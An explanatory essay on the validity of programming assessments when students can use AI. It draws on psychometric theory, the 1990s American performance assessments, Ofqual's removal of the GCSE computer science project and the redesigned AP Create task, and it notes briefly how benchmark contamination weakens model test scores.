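# Assessing programming competence when a model can write the code, and what this implies for testing models

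## What a test score is evidence of

Teachers, employers and AI developers judge programming ability mainly by looking at programs. A teacher runs a student's code against a set of test inputs. An employer gives applicants a coding task to do at home. An AI developer gives a language model (a system that learns from very large amounts of text and can also write code) a few hundred problems and counts how many it solves. Each uses the work to draw a conclusion about the person or model that produced it.

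It has become harder to conclude from a good score that a student can program. Since early 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT came into wide use, a student can paste an exercise into a chat window and hand in the result. Tests of models have a related problem, because a model's training data may contain both the question and its answer. Both are problems of validity, which was a central concept in the psychology of testing long before either arose. Validity is how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score.

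### One exercise and its construct

Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI*, give an example from an introductory Python course for students in non-technical subjects. Students had to write a function called `decrease_elements_by_x`. It takes a list of numbers and a positive number x, and returns a copy of the list with every value decreased by x, so that the inputs `[1, 2, 5]` and `2` produce `[-1, 0, 3]`. A beginner's solution looks something like this:

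```python
def decrease_elements_by_x(values, x):
    result = []
    for v in values:
        result.append(v - x)
    return result
```

Chen and colleagues describe a loop of this kind as "what we would like students to be able to write independently". A correct submission shows that the code works, but not that the student can write it independently. The instructors care about that ability, since they have no use for another copy of the function.

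The ability to write such a function unaided is a construct, meaning a skill or quality that a tester wants to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people" that the tester assumes will show up in test performance. The ability is postulated because nobody can observe it directly. No single result settles whether a student has it, so the tester has to build a case from several kinds of evidence.

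Their example is an imaginary test X, proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, so it is fairly safe to reject the idea that X measures academic ambition instead. Agreement with other measures of the same thing is convergent evidence, and a lack of agreement with measures of different things is discriminant evidence. For the list exercise, students who pass would ideally also pass a similar exercise under supervision, where somebody controls what help they can use, and passing would have little to do with who pays for a chatbot subscription.

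Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning of a score, not of the test itself. For example, five lines of Python can support the interpretation "this function works" without supporting the interpretation "this student can write loops".

Messick named two threats. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the skill. The list exercise involves no debugging and no reading of other people's code, so it would underrepresent "programming competence" badly even if every student wrote every line. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons other than the skill. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when poor readers fail a knowledge test because its wording is difficult. It can also make a test too easy, and Messick's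 examples are a reading passage that some pupils already know well and a sight-reading piece that a musician has already practised. Code from a chatbot has the same effect, because the score then overstates the person's skill.

Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the construct a test is meant to measure, and Messick admitted that people will disagree about it. Skill at explaining mathematical ideas is irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what American mathematics teachers' standards called "mathematical power". By the same reasoning, skill at getting good code out of a model is irrelevant to unaided programming but may be central to programming as a job.

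### The validity argument, step by step

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. The tester writes down every inference between the observed performance and the final decision, then looks for evidence for and against each one. Kane called the series of inferences the interpretive argument and the evaluation of them the validity argument. For the list exercise, the interpretive argument has three main steps.

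**From performance to score.** The instructor runs the function on some inputs and records a pass if the outputs are right. The inference from performance to score depends on decent tests. If the grader tries only the published example, a function that always returns `[-1, 0, 3]` gets full marks, so the grader needs to try more inputs. It also needs to check that the original list is unchanged after the call, because comparing only the returned list would miss a function that overwrites the original instead of making a copy.

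The instructor concludes from the pass that the student can write functions of this kind. This assumes that the student would also manage similar exercises, that the success came from understanding loops and lists, and that the skill would carry over outside the course. The preprint *When Students Use AI* treats these as separate inferences (generalization, explanation and extrapolation) in a chain of six, and places ten threats to validity along that chain. All of them depend on the student having produced the code, an assumption that instructors seldom used to write down.

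**From competence to decision.** The department admits the student to the next course. This decision is reasonable if that course requires this skill and an occasional wrong admission does little harm. It also needs separate evidence, such as how earlier students with the same results did in that course.

When a model writes the code, the first step still holds, because the function is correct and deserves its pass as a function. The second step fails, because the function would have passed whether or not the student knew what a loop was. The rule behind the third step may still be a good one, but the department is now applying it to an unsupported claim. Better test cases don't help, because they strengthen only the first step, which had not failed.

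*Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)* (Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe, 2026) proposes that before teachers set a task, they check for this failure by trying to meet the marking criteria with current AI tools and without the intended competence. The list exercise fails this check, which takes a minute to do. The framework is conceptual and comes with worked examples rather than trial results.

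### How much a pass should change the estimate

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 60 of 100 students are competent and that 95% of those 60 pass a test (the rest make a slip). Suppose also that 20% of the other 40 pass, through luck or half-remembered examples. Then 57 competent students and 8 others pass, so a pass raises the instructor's confidence that a student is competent from 60% to about 88% (57 of 65).

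In a hypothetical class of 100, 60 students are competent, and 95% of them pass a test. If the other 40 use a model and 95% of them pass too, 57 competent students and 38 others pass. Competent students then make up 60% of those who pass, the same as their share of the class, so the instructor learns nothing from a pass about whether a student is competent.

The general rule is Bayes' rule. In words, the probability that a student who passed is competent equals the share of all students who are competent and pass, divided by the share of all students who pass. With $C$ for "competent":

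$$P(C \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(\text{pass} \mid C)\,P(C) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

A pass multiplies the odds that a student is competent by the ratio of the pass rate among students who have the skill to the pass rate among those who lack it. That ratio is 4.75 when the rates are 95% and 20%, and 1 when both are 95%. The middle row below covers the case where half of the students who lack the skill use a model and the other half try on their own.

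| Pass rate among students without the skill | Passes per 100 students | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65 | 88% | 9% |
| 57.5% | 80 | 71% | 15% |
| 95% | 95 | 60% | 60% |

The averages alone are misleading in the second column. The class appears to improve from 65 passes to 95, but a pass is no longer evidence of competence. A fail is no longer informative either, because the few remaining fails are slips, which both groups make equally often.

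Setting more exercises of the same kind doesn't restore a pass's value as evidence of competence. In the first row, a second pass would raise confidence to about 97%, if passes are independent given competence. In the last row, ten passes leave it at 60%. Independence is doubtful in the middle row, because a student who used a model for one exercise probably used it for the next. A change would help if it lowered the pass rate among people without the skill but didn't affect the pass rate among competent people.

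The calculation is a simplification, since competence comes in degrees and an instructor rarely knows either pass rate. But it shows that what matters in any proposed new format is how often someone without the skill would pass anyway.

The same formula applies to a language model that may have seen the answer. Let $C$ stand for "the model can solve new problems of this kind". If the test has leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model without that capability may pass by reproducing a memorised solution. This raises the pass rate given "not $C$" and makes the score weaker evidence of $C$, as happened with the class. Messick's example of the practised sight-reading piece has the same problem. The 60% in the classroom was a proportion of students, but for a single model the prior can only be somebody's degree of belief.

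It is less clear that the idea of a construct applies unchanged to models. Cronbach and Meehl wrote about attributes of people. Messick used "score" more broadly, to include measures of groups, institutions and objects, so his principles do not rule out testing a machine. But they do not establish that evidence which separates competent from incompetent people will also separate capable from incapable models. The two pass rates used in Bayes' rule must therefore be determined separately for people and for models.

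### Performance assessment and authentic assessment

Some educators would say the problem is the exercise itself, which is small and artificial and has one obvious answer, and that a more realistic task would be better evidence. In a performance assessment, people carry out a task and an assessor judges the performance or its product. Writing a function is already a performance assessment, unlike a multiple-choice question about loops. Authentic assessment is performance assessment in which the task, setting and standards resemble those of the work the skill is for.

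The American educator Grant Wiggins, who did much to popularise the term "authentic assessment" around 1990, called an assessment authentic when the examiner looks directly at students' performance on worthwhile intellectual tasks, rather than at stand-ins such as short test items. He also wanted students to have the resources, feedback and chances to revise that adults have when they do such work. *A Five-Dimensional Framework for Authentic Assessment* (Gulikers, Bastiaens and Kirschner, 2004) starts from professional practice and proposes that students should face situations that call for the competences a professional would use there. It describes five dimensions along which an assessment can be more or less authentic: the task, the physical context, the social context, the form of the result and the criteria for judging it. A supporting study asked students and teachers at a vocational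 nursing college how important each dimension seemed. Their answers are evidence of what people perceive as authentic, but don't show whether authentic tasks give more trustworthy scores.

For the authorship problem, realism may even make things worse. The physical and social contexts of programming include documentation, colleagues and now AI tools. An authentic task would presumably allow all of these, and each makes it harder to say what one person can do unaided. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of a policy brief, a thoroughly realistic assignment, in which a model can choose the sources, weigh the positions and write the recommendations without the student making any of the decisions under assessment. Messick had a related worry about realistic simulations well before language models, and quoted Wiggins's own remark that "the complexity of context is made manageable by contextual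 clues". Some test-takers may succeed by responding to clues that have nothing to do with the skill. (Realistic tasks also take a long time, so a test can contain only a few of them, which limits the reliability of the scores.)

Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, drew two distinctions that clear up much of the disagreement. He separated performances from products, and assessing a performance for its own sake from using it as evidence of competence. A client who pays for a working website judges the product for its own sake, and if the site works, hardly cares who or what wrote the code. A teacher grading a submitted program treats the product as evidence about the student. An employer who sets a take-home task also uses the product as evidence about a person, even if the task looks exactly like the client's. An authentic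 task makes the product resemble real work, but does not make it stronger evidence of the person's competence.

### Cheating as a validity problem

Universities have mostly treated unauthorised use of models as misconduct. Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity matters more than cheating*, think the more important problem is validity, because the university certifies an ability that the student has not demonstrated. They find the usual reasons for calling cheating wrong weaker than they look. One is that cheats gain an unfair advantage, but where a university grades against fixed standards, one student's undeserved pass doesn't lower anybody else's grade, although graduates without the skills do devalue the degree. Another is that cheats miss out on learning, but so do students who spend their evenings at a part-time job, and no university punishes them for it.

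If that is the main harm, giving no credit for work that a model did is ordinary assessment and not a punishment, because the work is not evidence of the student's ability. An unenforceable rule can also mislead the department that sets it. If a department bans ChatGPT for the take-home list exercise and then marks the submissions as though everyone had obeyed, it is using the 88% figure when the true one may be 71% or 60%. Dawson and colleagues conclude that tasks which depend on students not using AI, but cannot prevent it, are of little use for high-stakes decisions. They see this as a defect in the assessment rather than in the student.

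The argument is strongest for pass-or-fail certification, and it is limited to systems with fixed standards. In hiring, where ten applicants may compete for one post, one who submits a model's work can take the job from somebody else, so the old complaint about fairness fully applies.

Dawson and colleagues also argue that measures against cheating can damage validity. Remote proctoring, in which software monitors students through webcams during an exam, may shut out some students who have the skill being tested. AI detectors catch some users but give assessors false confidence in the students they don't flag. Strict rules against working together discourage students from learning from one another and asking for feedback.

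These harms differ in kind. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that theorists use "validity" for two incompatible concerns: whether a score means what people take it to mean, and whether using it is justified. The harms from proctoring and detectors concern meaning, since they make particular scores misleading. The loss of peer learning is a consequence of the rule, but a score obtained under it could still be accurate. Messick would count consequences as part of validity, though even he separated harms caused by a flawed measurement from harms that follow an accurate one. A teacher choosing a format has to weigh both kinds, and it seems clearer to weigh them separately.

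Suppose that every student in the illustrative class who lacks the skill uses a model, and that a detector catches half of those who pass this way and never accuses anyone wrongly. Undeserved passes fall from 38 to 19, and the probability that a student who passes has the skill rises from 60% to 75%. An assessor who treats every unflagged submission as the student's own work will still put that probability too high, at 88%.

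Suppose that proctoring brings the pass rate among students without the skill back down to 20%, but that the software and the stress also lower the rate among competent students from 95% to 80%. A student who passes still has about an 86% chance of being competent. But more of the students who fail are misjudged, because 12 in 44 of them are now competent, compared with 3 in 35 if proctoring did not lower the pass rate of competent students.

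We can't tell from the research that Dawson and colleagues review which of these effects is larger. Students score lower in remotely proctored exams than in unsupervised online ones. Researchers have inferred that proctoring deters cheating, but scores would also drop if proctoring made capable students perform worse. Telling the two apart requires independent evidence of what the same students can do.

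## Realistic tasks in the school tests of the 1990s

In the early 1990s several American states, including California, Connecticut, Maryland and Vermont, began testing pupils with hands-on experiments, open-ended problems and portfolios of their work. Reformers wanted these tasks to replace or supplement multiple-choice tests. This was a large trial of authentic assessment. Machines could not yet do the work, so most of the trial's problems came from the realistic tasks themselves.

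### Why reformers wanted realistic tasks

Linn, Baker and Dunbar (1991), in *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment*, traced the new interest in realistic tasks to growing reliance on test results and growing unease about the tests. One complaint was that short items miss much of what schools teach. A multiple-choice grammar question, for example, tests knowledge that helps with writing but doesn't require pupils to write, as an essay does. A question from California's state tests illustrates what reformers wanted. James knows that half the students at his school get into the nearby public university and half get into the local private college. He adds the halves to get 100% and concludes that one of the two will surely accept him. Pupils had to explain why he may be wrong (the same students may get into both).

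The other complaint was that when results have consequences, teachers spend their time on what the test contains, so a test of isolated facts leads to lessons on isolated facts. Reformers hoped to use this effect to improve teaching by setting tasks worth practising. Linn, in *Educational Assessment*, examined the national version of this idea, which was to reform schools through a new examination system.

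Pupils can still get through an open-ended task by memorising the answer. Linn and colleagues retell the case of a geometry teacher in New York who won recognition for superior teaching because his pupils did so well on the state's Regents examination. Constructing a proof looks demanding, but these pupils were only reciting, because he had made them memorise the twelve proofs that might come up.

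### How much depends on the task

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, examined how much a pupil's score depends on which task the pupil gets. In their main science study, 186 fifth- and sixth-graders did three investigations with real equipment. The pupils compared three paper towels to find which soaked up the most water, used batteries and bulbs to work out what was inside six closed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry and light or dark places. Graders gave up to six points per task and generally looked at the procedure as well as the conclusion.

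The analysis used generalizability theory, which treats a score as one sample from all the scores a pupil might have got on other tasks, with other graders or on other days. It divides the variation in scores by source. Some variation arises because certain pupils are better overall, and some because certain tasks are harder for everyone. Person-by-task variance arises because individual pupils do better on some tasks, and worse on others, than their overall ability and the tasks' difficulty would predict.

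A small example with invented scores shows the calculation.

| Pupil | Paper towels | Circuits | Bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Cara | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The tasks are equally hard, since each has an average score of 3, but the pupils rank in a different order on each. Ben comes top on circuits and bottom on bugs. Amy's average is 4, so without person-by-task variance she would get 4 every time. Her scores differ from that by +1, −1 and 0. Ben's differ from his average by 0, +1 and −1, and Cara's by −1, 0 and +1. The squares of these nine differences add up to 6. Dividing that by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives a person-by-task variance of 1.5.

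The pupils' averages have a variance of 1. However, averages over three tasks would have a variance of 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 even if the pupils were equally able, which leaves 0.5 for real differences between them. The generalizability coefficient for an average over $n$ tasks is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{p}}{\sigma^2_{p} + \sigma^2_{pt}/n}$$

where $\sigma^2_{p}$ is the variance between pupils and $\sigma^2_{pt}$ the person-by-task variance. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and is roughly the correlation to expect if the same pupils took two different sets of $n$ tasks. For one task it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5), or 0.25. For three tasks it is 0.50, and it takes twelve to reach 0.80, the level that Shavelson and colleagues used as their target.

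Their real data looked much like this:

| Study | Person-by-task share of variance | Coefficient for one task | Tasks for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, about 50 pupils, 2 tasks | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics, 105 pupils, 3 written tasks | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California's science trial, 120 pupils, 5 tasks | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |

Differences between graders added almost nothing to the error, so one well-trained grader per task was enough. The same pattern appeared in adults. Retired sergeants and other examiners watched 150 Marine Corps riflemen carry out jobs such as installing a field telephone and performing CPR, and the person-by-task share was 55%. A dependable score would have required about 35 tasks. That number is not unusual, since a multiple-choice science test typically has 40 questions, but hands-on tasks take longer. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that, at 15 minutes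 per task, California would need two and a half hours of testing to establish a pupil's level in science.

Some reformers replied that the tasks were too unlike one another, but scores varied in the same way across the six closed boxes, which were about as similar as tasks can be. Making the tasks more alike would also reduce the breadth that was the reason for using them.

A smaller analysis, of 26 pupils who did the paper-towel and bug tasks in both May and October, complicates the explanation. The person-by-task share was 32%, but a further 59% came from pupils who did better on one task in spring and on the other in autumn. When pupils do each task only once, these two effects can't be told apart. Lee Cronbach and others had pressed this point, and the same researchers took it up in a 1999 paper, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*. The practical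 remedy hardly changes, because adding tasks averages out both kinds of error, but a single low score on the bug task may not mean that the pupil is bad even at that task.

### Vermont's portfolios

Vermont gave pupils and teachers much more freedom. From the 1991–92 school year, fourth- and eighth-graders collected their writing and mathematics in portfolios, and teachers graded samples for the state. In mathematics, each pupil submitted five to seven "best pieces", which graders marked from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. Rothman (1992) described Vermont's programme as the first statewide one to measure achievement partly by portfolio. The research organisation RAND evaluated the programme from the start.

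Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program*, compared the scores two teachers gave to the same work. The correlations averaged between 0.33 and 0.43, depending on subject and grade. On Vermont's standardised writing test, where every pupil answered the same prompt, they were 0.75 in fourth grade and 0.67 in eighth.

The grading looked more reliable when measured by raw agreement. Two graders gave the same mathematics score about 60% of the time, and on one eighth-grade criterion they did so for 89% of pupils. But on that criterion the first grader had given 92% of pupils the lowest possible score. Graders scoring at random in the same proportions would have agreed 85% of the time, and the correlation between the two graders' scores was only 0.35. Rothman reports that Daniel Koretz, who led the RAND study, considered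 the portfolio scores essentially meaningless.

Vermont's graders disagreed far more than those in the science studies, who hardly disagreed, most likely because the tasks in Vermont were freely chosen. In a sample of 57 eighth-grade mathematics portfolios from three schools, Koretz and colleagues counted about 80 different tasks, of which only two appeared in more than one school. Graders of a standard task can practise on sample answers to that task, but Vermont's had to apply general criteria to work they had never seen before. The researchers also suspected the complicated criteria and uneven training, and could not say which cause mattered most.

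In 1993 Vermont brought its graders to a single site for five days and had them discuss their disagreements twice a day. Koretz, Klein and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year*, compared graders' total scores for each pupil, summed across all pieces and criteria. In mathematics the correlation between graders rose from 0.60 to 0.72 in fourth grade and from 0.53 to 0.79 in eighth. In writing it barely changed, ending at 0.56 in fourth grade and 0.63 in eighth. Education Week (1993) reported that RAND's researchers called the writing correlations "low by any standards".

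Even with better grading, a pupil's scores still varied from task to task. *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994) reports that about 31% of the variance in mathematics scores on a typical criterion came from pupils doing better on some of their pieces than on others. Overall differences between pupils accounted for only 15% in fourth grade and 21% in eighth. For total scores to reach a reliability of 0.85, each portfolio would have needed more than 25 pieces and at least two graders, which would have taken over three hours of grading per pupil.

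Koretz and colleagues also noted that "a rater will not know whose work is represented on the page", because only about one in five teachers made pupils disclose the help they had received. About 70% of fourth-grade teachers banned help from parents or other outsiders, but only 39% of eighth-grade teachers did. Some teachers required revision, and a few generally forbade it.

Collecting more pieces would not have solved that. A parent who improves one piece probably improves the next, which makes the pupil's scores both higher and more consistent. In a reliability analysis, this steady help would look like a stable difference between pupils, so the scores would seem more dependable.

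### Starting from the task or from the construct

In a paper on performance assessment, issued as a report in 1992 and published in a journal in 1994, Messick distinguished two ways of designing such a test. In a task-driven design, the assessor picks a worthwhile task and grades how well people do it. In a construct-driven design, the assessor first decides which knowledge or skill (the construct) to measure, then what behaviour would reveal it, and finally which tasks would bring out that behaviour. The construct also determines what graders look for.

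A programming teacher who starts from the task might ask students to build a booking system for a sports club. A teacher who starts from the construct might decide to measure the ability to find faults, and look for broken programs that only a student with that ability could repair. The booking system is closer to a programmer's job, but a poor result on it is harder to interpret, because the student may have been unable to find a fault or may have misunderstood how the club takes bookings.

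Vermont's mathematics portfolios leaned towards a task-driven approach, although they had general criteria. Koretz and colleagues had difficulty checking whether the first year's scores were valid, partly because nobody had defined precisely enough which areas of achievement the portfolios should measure.

Messick also described the terms "authentic" and "direct" as "promissory validity claims". Someone who calls a test authentic promises that it leaves out nothing important, and someone who calls it direct promises that nothing irrelevant affects the score. The labels don't remove either of his two threats to validity, so someone still has to check the test for both.

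Linn and colleagues had set out what to check in 1991, with eight criteria for any new form of assessment.

| Criterion | What to find out | An example of the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | How the test changes teaching and study | Classes practise a formula for 20-minute essays |
| Fairness | Whether background, resources or biased graders affect scores | Some pupils have no calculator |
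| Transfer and generalizability | Whether results hold for other tasks and graders | Pupils do well on one science task and badly on another |
| Cognitive complexity | What thinking pupils actually do | A proof may be reasoning or recitation |
| Content quality | Whether experts consider the tasks sound and worth the time | A poor task teaches a misconception |
| Content coverage | Which parts of the subject are missing | Twelve proofs stand in for geometry |
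| Meaningfulness | Whether pupils find the problems worthwhile | Bored pupils do less than they could |
| Cost and efficiency | Whether schools can afford the testing and grading | Experiments cost far more than multiple choice |

They were sympathetic to realistic tasks, and thought that testers had often overemphasised reliability at the expense of validity. But they insisted that looking valid is not enough. Realistic tasks are not necessarily fairer, for instance. In the national tests of 1988, the gap between Black and White pupils was nearly the same for essays as for reading, which was mostly multiple choice. In eighth grade it was 0.68 standard deviations in writing and 0.65 in reading.

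### The defenders' evidence

Vermont's programme seemed to change teaching as its designers wanted. In the survey by Koretz and colleagues, 83% of fourth-grade teachers and 63% of eighth-grade teachers said they now spent more time on problem-solving techniques, and even more had pupils write about mathematics. But most teachers also spent less time on computation. About half thought the portfolios were helping pupils learn mathematics better, and 40% saw no difference. These are teachers' own reports, from roughly half of those eligible, and they do not measure learning, but they support the claim that tests influence lessons.

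The evidence that hands-on tasks measure skills that short items miss is harder to interpret. Shavelson and colleagues tested their 186 pupils on circuits and bugs by watching them work, grading their notebooks, and using computer simulations and short-answer questions. The correlation between any two of these four methods averaged only 0.42. The researchers concluded that different methods may measure different aspects of achievement, which would support the case for hands-on tasks. However, only 3% of the variance came from pupils doing consistently better under one method than another, and by the paper's formula, the average correlation would rise to about 0.86 with a very large number of tasks. Much of the apparent difference between methods may therefore come from using too few tasks, although averaging over all four methods could hide a real difference for the short-answer questions.

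The measurement problems mattered more for some uses of the scores than for others. Errors in individual scores largely cancel out in an average over thousands of pupils, so Vermont could report statewide averages with small margins of error even in 1992. But Education Week (1995) reported that, after seven years of development, writing scores had only recently become reliable enough to publish below state level. It also reported a warning that Kentucky's system of portfolios and performance tasks might not yet be reliable enough to justify rewarding and punishing schools. RAND's *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995) judged the programme largely unsuccessful so far at producing high-quality data on pupils, but promising in its effects on instruction. A college could reasonably copy Vermont to improve its lessons, but it has much less reason to do so to certify individual programmers.

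### What "authentic" came to promise

Enthusiasm for authentic assessment outlasted these results, especially in universities. Ajjawi, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *From authentic assessment to authenticity in assessment*, found that advocates credited it with preparing students for jobs, motivating them, making assessment more inclusive, reducing cheating and keeping out generative AI. Yet definitions varied so much that it was hard to know what had produced any benefit. They suggest the vagueness may even make the term more popular, because people can agree that authenticity is good without agreeing on what it is.

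In practice most designs copy tasks from the workplace, but it isn't always clear which workplace to copy. Only a minority of Australian science graduates work in science, for example, so a realistic laboratory task may resemble a job that most of them will never have. Grading can also make a task less realistic. Many professions value honest reflection, but students may embellish reflections they write for a grade.

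Ajjawi and colleagues call evidence that authentic assessment protects against cheating "curiously absent". They cite research showing that companies that sell finished assignments already supply many kinds of authentic work, and a study in engineering education in which AI tools could produce some project reports and reflections good enough for at least a borderline pass. Their paper is a critical essay rather than a trial, and they want to rethink authenticity, not abandon it. They accept that students who find a task meaningful may be more inclined to do it themselves.

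## Two national school programming projects

Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, had much the same aim as the American reformers of the 1990s when it planned a new GCSE in computer science. (GCSEs are qualifications that pupils in England usually take at 16.) In 2014 it decided to count a programming project towards the grade, because a project would show pupils' skills in a more realistic setting. It called the decision finely balanced, since its general policy was to allow coursework only where an exam couldn't test the content validly. By summer 2018, when the first pupils were due to finish the new course, the project no longer counted towards the grade.

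Five years before ChatGPT came out, Ofqual dropped its programming project because solutions had appeared on web forums. In the United States, the College Board, the non-profit that runs the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, had a similar project when ChatGPT was released. It kept the project but changed how pupils answer questions about it.

### England's twenty-hour project

Ofqual's *Consultation on revised assessment arrangements for GCSE computer science* (2017) explains that the government required pupils to learn to "design, write, test and refine programs", and that the exam boards, which write and grade the exams, tested those skills largely through the project. A board released a problem at the start of the school year. Pupils solved it in class over 20 hours, finishing by 31 March, and handed in a report containing their program and an evaluation of it. Teachers graded the reports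 and the board checked a sample. The project counted for 20% of the marks, and two exam papers counted for the rest.

The problem therefore had to stay secret for seven months. The boards barred pupils and teachers from discussing it outside the 20 hours, visited a sample of schools, and compared project marks with exam marks. They released the problems on 1 September 2017, and these soon turned up on forums and on sites where programmers share code. One person who asked for help got a full solution within half an hour, and by November the post had more than 2,500 views. Some of the people asking seem to have been teachers. A reply on a teachers' forum mentioned "literally hundreds" of solutions online. (Public benchmarks for language models have a similar weakness.)

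The number of views doesn't show how many pupils copied. Some posts could have come from programmers with a similar problem, and Ofqual admitted that even an exact match with a published solution didn't prove cheating, because a pupil might have arrived at it independently. Its firmer evidence came from the older GCSE, which ended in 2017. One board suspected malpractice at around 10% of the schools offering it, and investigators had confirmed malpractice in almost two-thirds of the resolved cases. But coursework counted for up to 60% of some older versions, and pupils had longer to do it, so the new project might have tempted fewer pupils to cheat.

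The secrecy rules had also defeated the purpose of having a project. Professional programmers build on existing code and ask colleagues for advice, but the rules stopped pupils from doing either freely. In Messick's terms, the leaks added construct-irrelevant variance, and the measures against them made the project less like the programming it was meant to represent.

### Taking the project out of the grade

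Two of the four boards still wanted the project to count in 2018. One argument was that a project worth only 20% of the marks could do little damage. That may be right for the national ranking, but it is less convincing for an individual pupil. A pupil who averages 60% in the exams would get 58% overall with a project mark of 50%, but 67% with a copied project that scored 95%, which could easily mean a higher grade. Ofqual (2018) made the same point about pupils close to a grade boundary.

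Ofqual had considered loosening the rules to allow more outside help, and giving the project a separate grade. Looser rules would have been unfair to pupils who had already finished under the strict ones. A separate grade would still have rewarded undetected copying, and there was little time to write new mark schemes.

Ofqual received 2,556 responses to a consultation that lasted less than four weeks. Jersey Evening Post's *Coursework removed from GCSE computer science grades over cheating fears* (2018) quotes Ofqual's figure that 75% of respondents wanted changes, but the education magazine Tes reported that 54% opposed excluding the project from grades. Ofqual went ahead in January 2018. Schools still had to set aside 20 hours for the project, but only the exams determined the grade.

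The boards had already written the 2018 papers on the assumption that the project would cover most of the programming, so the share of the grade for analysing problems and for designing, programming and refining solutions fell from 30% to between 15% and 20%, according to Ofqual's *Future assessment arrangements for GCSE computer science* (2018). Ofqual took some reassurance from Computing at School, a teachers' association, which found that between 24% and 42% of the marks in the 2018 exams were for knowledge and skills that the project should have developed. But this doesn't show that pupils who earned those marks could have built a program over 20 hours. Schools also told Ofqual that pupils had got the grades they expected, but that could happen with an exam that leaves out much of the programming.

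### Programming under exam conditions

Ofqual weighed ten long-term options. One was to bring back the project and have teachers question each pupil aloud to check that the work was the pupil's own. Ofqual found limited support for this, mainly because of the burden on teachers, and saw risks in asking them all to apply a common mark scheme. Another option was to release material in advance, let pupils write programs with it, and ask about those programs in the exam. Ofqual worried that the questions would become predictable.

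Ofqual's *Decisions on future assessment arrangements for GCSE (9 to 1) computer science* made the subject assessed entirely by exam from 2022. The exam boards set and mark the exams, which all pupils sit at the same time under supervision. At least one exam must require pupils to design, write, test and refine a program, although these steps can be separate questions. The weight of programming and problem-solving skills rose back to 30%, and head teachers must confirm that pupils had the chance to program during the course. Pupils therefore have no graded coursework to do with AI, and using a chatbot at home can affect their grade only through how much they learn.

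Some respondents objected that an exam can't capture creativity or resilience. Ofqual replied that exams are "by their nature artificial constructs", and that an exam at a computer might still be more realistic than the old project had been under its secrecy rules. But it also allowed exams on paper, because not every school has enough computers for all its pupils at once. Pupils can't run their code on paper, so a paper exam is weaker evidence that they can test and refine a program, and the same grade from two boards may not mean quite the same thing. Ofqual also recognised that some disabled pupils, such as those who tire quickly, might do worse in an exam than on a project, which would lower their scores for a reason unrelated to programming.

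### The AP Create performance task

AP Computer Science Principles is an introductory course in American high schools, and some colleges give credit for a good score. In its Create performance task, pupils choose what program to develop, so they can't all use a single leaked solution, as pupils in England could. Letting pupils choose gives much less protection against a language model, which can write whatever program a pupil asks for.

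Until the 2023–24 school year, pupils submitted written answers about their program along with the code, so a model could supply both. According to *AP CSP*, a College Board page on the changes, the organisation considered ChatGPT and similar tools, collected feedback from school and college educators, and moved the written answers into the exam. The reasons it gave concern what the tools could do, and unlike Ofqual, it gave no figures for actual misuse.

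The College Board's *AP Computer Science Principles* sets out the current format, which works like this:

1. Pupils get at least nine hours of class time to develop the program, and can also work on it at home. They may use any programming language, work with partners and use AI tools, as long as they credit the help in the code's comments. Teachers can't give feedback until pupils have submitted the work.
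2. By 30 April, each pupil submits the code, a video of the program running and a code extract called the Personalized Project Reference. The extract consists of screenshots showing a procedure (a named block of code, like a Python function) and a list, and how the program uses each of them. The procedure has to include a loop and a conditional. Pupils must remove all comments first, so the extract can't double as a sheet of notes.
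3. In May, pupils take a supervised three-hour exam. Multiple-choice questions take up two hours and 70% of the score. In the other hour, pupils answer four written prompts about their own program, with the extract in front of them. The prompts differ from year to year.
4. Trained graders award up to six points: one for the video, one for a program that meets the requirements, and one for each written answer. These make up the remaining 30% of the score. If the six points count equally, the supervised answers are worth 20% and the submitted work 10%.

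The College Board's *AP Computer Science Principles Written Response Prompts* (2026) asked pupils, among other things, to write a call that their procedure would accept but handle incorrectly, and to explain why. Suppose a pupil's extract contained this (invented) procedure for finding the highest temperature in a list:

```python
def highest(temps):
    best = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t > best:
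            best = t
    return best
```

A good answer would be `highest([-5, -2])`. This returns 0 instead of -2, because `best` starts at 0 and no negative number is greater. The program may have worked in the video, with summer temperatures. To find the fault without running the code, the pupil has to follow what the loop does.

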